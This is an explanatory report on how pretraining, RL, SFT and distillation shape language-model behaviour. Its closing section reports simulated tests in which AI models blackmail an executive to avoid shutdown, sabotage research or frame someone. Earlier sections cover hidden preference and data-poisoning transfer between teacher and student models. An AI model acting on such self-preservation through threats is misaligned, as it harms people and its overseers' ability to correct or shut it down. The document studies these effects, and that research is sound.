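Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. On the competition exam AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the RL model solved. In a check on only two problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's responses.

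Even if the conclusion is right, the comparison shows only what was present before RL, not that the reasoning came from ordinary web text. Many of the tests used Qwen2.5 base models, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in those models' training data. For programming and visual problems, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

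### What the base model must supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what the base model had learned. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

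In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL improved pass@1 on these problems but not pass@128, which was already near its maximum. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when it used training problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not produce reliable gains because the problems were too hard.

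A second experiment varied the pretraining data and kept the RL recipe fixed. In pretraining, models saw problems of every difficulty in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. RL then used difficult problems from both settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

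That 1% contained only elementary problems, so it taught the model the parts of a long solution but not how to combine them in the new setting. Some of the correct solutions to harder problems were also structured differently from those in the familiar setting. Neither the pretraining examples nor RL was enough alone, so most of the final ability came from the interaction between them.

Reinforcement learning can in effect create a new solution by amplifying steps the base model could already take. If a problem requires ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 90% raises the overall rate to about 35%. No feasible pass@k test of the base model would have found the complete solution. Yue and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues,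 whose results suggest that the difference lies in how thoroughly pretraining covered the test problems.

Midtraining can supply some of what RL depends on. With the same total compute, midtraining on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RL alone. These models are tiny and were trained only on artificial arithmetic, so the 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to ordinary pretraining.

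### Gains hidden behind losses

Pass@k measures the net result of gains on some problems and losses on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the gains and losses separately for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. After RL, the model could solve a noticeable fraction of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

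They trace the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight responses is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already

$$1-\left(\tfrac78\right)^{256}\approx 1$$

Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

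When the researchers trained only on problems where none of eight responses was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their version of RL gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so it could make those answers less likely even with no correct ones to reinforce. The probability moved to other responses, some of them correct.

That result weakens the claim that RL can only narrow what a model can solve, but it doesn't show that the correct solutions were new. Even without a successful attempt to copy, training may have uncovered solutions that the base model would rarely have written. Failing 256 times doesn't establish that a solution was absent, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues analyze this sampling noise, but no finite number of attempts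 can prove that the original probability was zero.

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) concentrates training on problems with few or no successes and gives successes less weight. GRPO is the standard algorithm that compares each response with its group.

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
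| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

RL therefore need not cause the loss at many attempts. But the gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30, and all these experiments used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters.

Liu's theorem seems to suggest the opposite, since it proves that any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. But the proof assumes that each strategy is the only way, or nearly the only way, to solve certain problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any of them. The theorem also starts from a fixed list of strategies, so it can't be evidence that RL never creates a new one.

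Other recent work is also divided. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can enable the model to solve new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which outputs the model produces but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. For standard mathematics tests, the evidence favors amplification as the main effect. RL can also teach the model to combine skills in new ways when the base model already has each skill and the training problems are slightly too hard for it.

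### SFT demonstrations that still matter after RL

RL can also magnify differences that come from SFT. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, each on a different set of 2,000 demonstrations. The model had tools for zooming into an image and running code. All three sets included the same 500 examples without tool calls. The other 1,500 examples each had one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three models then received the same RL on the same questions, with rewards only for correct final answers.

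| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Responses using tools after SFT | Responses using tools after RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

The choice of demonstrations had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on tool use, where RL widened the gap between the first and last models from 17 points to 70. The same RL recipe made the first model use tools more and the last model use them less, so comparing only the last model before and after RL would wrongly attribute the drop to RL alone.

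Hu and colleagues explain the divergence with an idealized equation. Let $I$ be the share of responses that use tools, $C$ the accuracy of those responses, and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool use grows only if responses with tools succeed more often than responses without them. After SFT on the demonstrations with four or more calls, access to tools lowered the model's accuracy from 63.5% to 43.5%, so RL could improve accuracy by reducing their use.

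The cause may be the amount of reasoning before each call rather than the number of calls. Demonstrations with one call averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before it, compared with 161 before each call in demonstrations with four or more. The researchers therefore kept only the demonstrations with the longest reasoning per call from the set with four or more calls. These made up about a quarter of that set's training text, and were repeated to keep the total amount of SFT about the same. After RL, the model trained on this subset was more accurate on all five tests than the one trained on the full set. Tool use did not consistently rise, so the better demonstrations seem mainly to have taught the model to use tools well rather than more often.

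### Finding the responses that taught a behavior

These experiments change the data before RL. Finding which responses during RL caused a behavior is harder, as Nautiyal (2026) shows in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* with a test called BehaviorTrace. A rollout is one response that the model writes during RL. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten SFT examples, repeated over 200 steps, introduced the association. During the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps, about half the responses could earn a large bonus by containing "QZXBT". The attribution methods had to find the responses that earned it.

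In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the bonus responses lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 points across three random seeds, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. With the first seed, though, the behavior still occurred about 65% of the time without the bonus responses. Much of it therefore came from the ten SFT examples, and RL strengthened it.

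In the main experiment, gradient methods identified the steps where the model was learning rather than the responses that taught the behavior. About 40% of the responses they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, did about as well and beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. RL updates the model only when responses in a group earn different rewards, and the bonus created such differences. Every response in a step also shared one gradient, so the methods could not distinguish between responses in the same step.

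Nautiyal then took a new set of responses from the checkpoint at step 100 and computed a separate gradient for each. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so the model assigned low probability to responses without it. A simple fluency score, the average log-probability of a response's tokens, could therefore identify the behavior at least as well as the gradient methods.

The table shows the results after correcting for fluency. Each number is the chance that a method ranks a response with the behavior above one without it from the same group. Guessing would score 0.5.

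| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

A researcher with only one run could have concluded that direction works and size doesn't, or the reverse. Even without retraining, sampling new responses from the seed-1 checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The three seeds also differed in how often the behavior appeared in final test responses (100%, 40% and 70%).

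One signal was consistent across all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone with a target gradient computed where those tokens occurred in actual responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target came from an artificial reply that began with "QZXBT", the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The many other tokens in a whole response hide this signal, so scoring individual tokens may work better than scoring responses.

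That is still only a lead, because a text search would find "QZXBT" without any gradients. Flattery or deception can be spread across an entire response, with no single token to score. Xiao and Aranguri's method for tracing a behavior to preference pairs has not yet been tested in this kind of training.

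## How does a teacher model's training data reach a student model?

In distillation, a student model learns from text written by a teacher model, so documents in the teacher's training data can affect the student indirectly. Olmo 3 Think's main teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whose developers released the models but not the training data. Even a perfect search of Olmo 3's public corpus would miss a document that affected Olmo 3 Think only through these teachers.

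### Where attribution over the student's data stops

Let $p_T(y)$ be the probability that the teacher writes response $y$, and $I_f(y)$ the influence of that response on a behavior $f$ of the student. If the student trains on a large sample of the teacher's responses, extra weight $\varepsilon$ on a document in the teacher's corpus changes the student's behavior at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_y I_f(y)\,\frac{dp_T(y)}{d\varepsilon} \qquad \frac{dp_T(y)}{d\varepsilon} = p_T(y)\,\nabla\log p_T(y)^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon}$$

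The factor $d\theta_T/d\varepsilon$ is the document's ordinary influence on the teacher's parameters. The gradient converts it into a change in how often the teacher generates each response, and $I_f(y)$ converts that into a change in the student.

Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with either flattery or a plain reply. Flattering replies have an influence of +5 on the student's behavior, and plain ones have −1. If a unit of extra weight on a document in the teacher's training data makes flattery 2 percentage points more likely, that document's influence on the student is $5\times0.02 + (-1)\times(-0.02) = 0.12$. A document that doesn't affect the teacher's choice has an influence of 0. Attribution over the student's dataset gives the same +5 and −1 in both cases. It can identify which responses mattered, but calculating the influence of the teacher's documents also requires the teacher's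 parameters and training data.

The direct experiment has more steps than the ones in earlier sections. A researcher would remove the document from the teacher's corpus, retrain the teacher, have it answer the same prompts, apply the same filters, and retrain the student. The teacher's answers also vary with the random seed used for sampling, so the researcher would have to repeat the whole sequence several times. If the student's pretraining corpus also contains the document, the result will depend on whether the researcher removes it there too.

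### Preferences in number sequences

A teacher's text can change a student even when the text has no apparent connection to the change. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their best-known experiment, in which a teacher is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes names cats as its favorite animal and even writes "Purrfect!" in its replies. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

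Abilities can pass through unrelated text too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have strengthened an existing ability rather than added a new one.

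Much of the transfer seems to come from a small share of the tokens. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues attribute it to divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different biases would write different next tokens. These made up about 5% to 18% of the tokens. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer.

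### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. Training for the trait moves the teacher by $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the parameters into a change in the model's outputs on the unrelated prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then shift by $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, it moves by

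$$\Delta_S = \alpha\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change whenever that change affects the unrelated outputs, and it never moves against that change. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step, its change points in a direction that strengthens the trait, so the student's step strengthens the trait too.

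For example, suppose a trait depends on parameter $a$, and the model's number sequences depend on $a+b$. Training for the trait raises the teacher's $a$ by 1, which also raises $a+b$ by 1. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to match the new number sequences raises $a$ and $b$ by 0.5 each, acquiring half of the trait. In a student with a different starting point, the number sequences might depend on $b-a$ instead. Matching the same shift would then lower $a$ by 0.5, moving the student away from the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows in a similar derivation that the shared starting point matters because it gives both models the same $J$.

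The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. A teacher that has moved farther gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from handwritten-digit classifiers that the alignment can last through many steps. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so it doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting points.

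### Transfer between different models

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. It proposes that a teacher writing numbers behaves much like a random network, so the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is arbitrary, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure can recover the preference. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between unrelated models, which fits this argument, but later experiments contradict it.

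In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with about 1 billion. Students trained on number sequences written by teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal, while control students trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median gain over the matched control in those runs.

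| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
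| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeds chance in every row, so it does not require a shared starting point. But it is far stronger between copies of the same base model. The theorem applies only to those copies, because its $\theta_0$ is the point where both the teacher and the student begin fine-tuning. It does not cover two Pythia models that start pretraining from the same random weights but receive the data in different orders, because they already differ when fine-tuning starts.

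The medians leave out the less successful runs, so they overstate typical transfer between different models. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after long training that made the student worse at predicting text, though this was hardly a problem with OLMo.

Transfer also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that LoRA transferred a preference in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but full fine-tuning, which updates all parameters, did not. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer with full fine-tuning in the 160-million-parameter Pythia. The risk to a developer who fully fine-tunes a large model is therefore uncertain.

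### Dividing the credit for a hidden preference

With Pythia, the biased number sequences raised the student's preference by a median of 35 points in successful runs with a matching base model, and by about 1 point with an unrelated one. The matching base model doesn't acquire the preference from unbiased numbers. By the method of the four-run example, nearly all of the effect is therefore an interaction between the student's base model and its fine-tuning data. The content of the preference comes from the data or instruction that gave the teacher its preference.

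This makes reasoning by elimination unreliable. A developer might search the fine-tuning data, find no mention of the animal, and conclude that the preference came from pretraining. An accurate influence method could assign high scores to the number sequences, but the developer could not tell why by reading the sequences.

The same fine-tuning dataset can also have a large or small effect depending on how far the student's pretraining has progressed. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 checkpoints of each Pythia model. When the teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, transfer stayed weak until a sharp rise late in pretraining, even though the early teachers had already learned the preference almost perfectly. The researchers then paired teachers and students from different checkpoints and found that some checkpoints were better teachers than students. A formula that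 multiplied one number for the teacher's checkpoint by another for the student's, with a correction for checkpoints close together, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

Number frequencies alone sometimes carried much of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its responses with each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's responses with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. This removed any connection between a number and its context, yet the new sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia. In OLMo they preserved only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers nearly eliminated transfer in larger, instruction-tuned models.

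### Changing the teacher's documents

Tang and colleagues also tested the full path from the teacher's data to the student on a small scale. They fine-tuned Pythia teachers on synthetic documents that present the bear as the animal people love most. Each student then wrote continuations of ordinary web text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The researchers excluded passages that mentioned bears or related words. They then changed the documents, trained new teachers and repeated the distillation.

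Removing the statements about bears from more and more of the teacher's documents steadily weakened the student's preference, and removing them from every document nearly eliminated it. This result directly links a group of the teacher's training documents to a behavior of the student.

Moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about the same but substantially reduced what the teacher passed on to the student. Writing them in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the student's. A document's effect on the teacher's visible behavior therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the student.

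In this setting, the teacher's probabilities include a value for "bear" at every position, even when the word never appears in the text, so part of the preference can pass to the student directly. When only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position were used, excluding animal names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it between copies of the same model. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. The bear preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from different families.

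These experiments changed hundreds or thousands of documents in the teacher's fine-tuning data and used models small enough to retrain many times. None of the studies considered here repeated the sequence after removing documents from a large teacher's pretraining data.

### Hidden signals or subtle meaning

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found strong transfer between model families using ordinary text instead of numbers. A teacher model instructed to favor a particular person, country or religion gave short answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed answers that referred to the favored subject and trained other models on the rest.

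After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favorite in 96% of test responses and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 74%. Gemma 4 did so in only 6%, although Google also made that model. For Catholicism, the rates were 12% for Qwen, 40% for Llama and 38% for Gemma 4. When models were trained on answers from an unbiased teacher, the rates were 0% for both subjects.

When the researchers first described this effect in the LessWrong post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, commenters disputed whether it should count as subliminal learning. The teachers' answers contained faint associations with the subjects they favored. Asked for the color of joy, the teacher that favored Catholicism answered "Gold", while the one that favored the United Kingdom chose cornflower blue and described winter as a tweed cloak. One commenter proposed calling the effect "subtle generalization"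 and reserving "subliminal learning" for signals that don't pass between different models. Another distinguished associations that exist in the world, such as the one between tweed and Britain, from associations that exist only within one model's parameters. Different models can learn only the first kind from their own pretraining text.

The distinction matters for detection because another model can in principle recognize an association that exists in the world. A commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, with the most obvious examples removed, and asked it to identify the subject. Claude identified the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia for the Stalin dataset, and failed on Catholicism and Reagan. This was one quick trial per dataset with and without extended reasoning, and Claude had information about what sort of signal to look for.

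The students' mistakes also suggest that meaning plays a part. Models trained on the Stalin data often preferred Lenin, and some trained on the Catholicism data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. There is no reason an arbitrary pattern in the parameters would lead to such closely related preferences.

But the obvious examples don't explain the whole effect. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov and colleagues report that the preference survived when a model given its subject removed suspicious answers, and when another model paraphrased every answer. They also made datasets by pushing the teacher's internal activity towards the subject while it wrote. Some of these datasets expressed the preference openly but transferred it less well. They write that they don't know what carries the preference.

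Draganov and colleagues tentatively offer the best explanation so far. Models pretrained on similar text may learn the same associations, so that many small differences in wording and framing point towards the same subject in all of them. The teacher's answers would then activate associations that the student learned in pretraining. However, Tang and colleagues found that some preferences passed between different models through numbers, so transfer between model families is not enough to prove that a signal has a meaning.

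### An attitude to harm in science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that an attitude to human safety can spread in a similar way to a harmless preference for an animal. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to reach a goal, and another to avoid such risks. Both learned from the same 22 scenarios with opposite endings. Their general abilities and rates of complying with harmful requests did not change significantly.

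The two teachers and an unmodified copy then answered questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen started with 16,364 questions and kept only those that every version of the teacher answered correctly. The resulting datasets contained the same questions, only correct answers, and no harmful requests or refusals. They fine-tuned students on each dataset and tested them on ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between pursuing an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

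| Model tested | Harm-accepting version or teacher | Unmodified version or teacher | Harm-avoiding version or teacher | Gap between the two trained attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students reproduced 88% and 75% of the gap between their teachers. IBM's Granite has a different base model, so the transfer crossed model families. Students based on Mistral's Ministral-8B showed the same order. But when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher, the gaps were smaller, and Granite students hardly differed.

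The transfer was also narrow, since the teacher's attitude had no consistent effect on two tests of whether a model complies with users' harmful requests. The significance tests compare students on the same scenarios and don't measure how results vary between training runs. The researchers deliberately made the teachers differ, so the effect might be much smaller with two ordinary teachers.

The students learned part of the attitude from the teachers' word choices. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have written different next tokens. Excluding those positions from training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite, while excluding the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce it. The gap also remained when another model rewrote all the answers. Unlike a sequence of numbers, an explanation can reflect a cautious or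 goal-directed way of thinking, so the attitude may lie partly in the reasoning itself.

Later preference tuning narrowed the difference but did not remove it. After DPO on general safety data, the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the student of the unmodified teacher. That is a gap of 12.8 points, down from 14.6 before DPO. For Granite, the gap fell from 16.6 points to 7.0.

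Unrelated fine-tuning data can therefore carry traces of its teacher's character, which the earlier test for elicited behavior had to allow for. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the teacher accounted for the difference when a student became more willing to accept harm after training on correct science answers. Without knowing about the teacher, one might attribute that change to the base model.

### Recognizing the teacher

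Identifying a student's teacher is a first step towards tracing the teacher's training data. Sun and colleagues' classifier could recognize a model from its own writing, but recognizing a teacher from its student's writing is harder. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students, each on text from one of five candidate teachers. Text similarity measures were almost useless for identifying the teacher, and the teacher did not reliably assign high probability to its student's text.

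Grammatical patterns were better for identifying the teacher. The researchers trained a simple classifier on which of the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb, appeared. It identified the teacher in roughly 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The method works only if the true teacher is among the candidates. Further fine-tuning, several teachers for one student, or teachers with similar training data could obscure the pattern.

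A researcher with access to the models' probabilities can examine individual sentences. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied student models that had learned to reason from a teacher's written solutions. They fed each student's new answers to the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence's score under each model is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The next table illustrates the four categories of sentence with invented scores.

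| Category | Student before distillation | Teacher | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Boosted | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| From the teacher | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| From the student | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

On difficult mathematics and science questions, boosted sentences and teacher sentences together made up over 70% of the total on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where a reasoning model often analyzes the question and plans its work. Boosted sentences resemble elicited behavior because the student could already produce them and distillation made them more likely.

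The categories compare probabilities, so they can't rule out that a different reasoning model would have taught the student the same sentence. The method can connect a sentence to the teacher, but not to the documents that taught the teacher to write it.

A teacher can influence a student without writing any of its training text. In a variant of Tang and Yen's experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored those answers. The students of the two trained teachers still differed in harm avoidance by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite.

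In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted such a trace. Their evaluator gave each response in reinforcement learning a single score and secretly favored certain harmless features, such as a style of quotation marks or one of two valid ways to solve a problem. On a scale of 0 to 100 with a 5% adjustment, a response that would otherwise score 80 gets 85 with the favored feature and 75 with the alternative. Students trained on these scores used the favored features more often, by 6 to 65 percentage points when the evaluator marked only one feature. In calibrated tests, the researchers detected all eight marked models and wrongly flagged none of 40 others. The test relies on a pattern that the evaluator's owner chose in advance, so it can't identify an evaluator that left no deliberate mark.

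### From the teacher to its training data

An outsider who knows which model was the teacher can look up its training corpus only if the developer has published it. Even then, they would need to find the documents that influenced the student's behavior.

Distillation can hide which images a teacher model was trained on. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that create a picture through many small steps, and students that learn from these teachers' pictures to create one in a single step. Existing tests can often detect whether a particular image was in a model's training set, because a model usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones. Three such tests did better than chance on the teachers but were close to chance on the students, which had never processed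 the original images.

The students' images still carried a trace of the teacher's training set as a whole. The researchers compared sets of images by their maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and found that the students' images were consistently closer to the teacher's training images than to similar images the teacher had not used. To test a disputed collection, they drew many random subsets and counted how often the collection was closer to the student's output than a reference collection was. The test worked even when only a minority of the disputed images had been in the teacher's training set.

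None of the language-model methods above does the equivalent. Researchers can use grammatical patterns or planted scores to identify a teacher, and sentence probabilities to compare known models. Tang and colleagues linked the teacher's documents to the student's behavior, but they knew which documents to change and could retrain both models. A test like the one for images would need a candidate corpus and a comparable set of text that the teacher had never trained on. Such a set is hard to find in web text because separate corpora often contain copies of the same pages. Even a successful test would show only that the teacher had trained on the corpus. To learn whether the corpus caused a particular behavior in the student, a researcher would still have to change the corpus, retrain the teacher and repeat the distillation.

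## Where do blackmail and other misaligned behaviors come from?

Retraining a large model on a changed pretraining corpus is usually too expensive, so a developer has to infer the origin of misbehavior from less direct evidence. In May 2026, Anthropic did this for blackmail, which its models had shown in simulated tests, and concluded that the original source was pretraining text about evil AI. Pretraining may also be the source of the broad harmful character that appears in emergent misalignment, even though fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data triggers it.

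### The blackmail test

In the test, an AI with access to a company's email discovers that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave the models a goal, a threat and the means to respond to it, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic says it has not seen the behavior in real deployments.

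Models from different developers might blackmail at similar rates because they all learned the behavior from the same web text. It could also be because the developers' fine-tuning had the same gaps, or because the scenario strongly suggests blackmail as the next step.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations, and a longer technical version, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, divides the first of them into two. That leaves three hypotheses:

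- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless accidentally encouraged the behavior.
- The behavior was a bad generalization from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training didn't cover such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would act.

Both versions identify the third as the main cause. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own with tools.

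Anthropic said on social media that it believes the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", as quoted in Futurism's *Blame Game*. It added that its fine-tuning at the time made the behavior neither worse nor better.

### The evidence for a pretraining origin

When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its fine-tuning on a model from Haiku, its smallest class, the rate of misaligned behavior fell slightly and then leveled off early. Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a related test where the model can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though the rate was high even then. They interpret this as the model leaving the character that safety training had taught it. If so, fine-tuning had helped somewhat, and "neither worse nor better" is only roughly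 true.

In a third experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories. Reinforcement learning also reduced misaligned behavior even in a model without special preparation, which they count as evidence against the first two hypotheses.

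These experiments are stronger evidence against the first hypothesis than against the second. The smaller fine-tuning run focused on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. Neither included the large-scale training on coding and other tasks that the second hypothesis is about. A model could learn from such tasks to pursue its goal by any available means, and harmlessness training could still reduce the resulting behavior.

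### Remedies and their results

The first five rows of the table give Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The last row gives only the blackmail rate, from a separate experiment.

| Added training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resists a similar temptation | 22% | 15% |
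| The same kind of situation, with responses that discuss the AI's values | 22% | 3% |
| A larger set of such responses, 85 million tokens | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 22% | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 22% | 19% |
| Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% | 19% |

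The result for the advice data is the most surprising, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI uses no tools. With 1/28 as much text, the advice data produced the same improvement as the set of closely matched situations. But it hardly helped without the final rewrite, so the effect depended on how well the responses were written.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less informative because Anthropic had trained it directly on situations resembling the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

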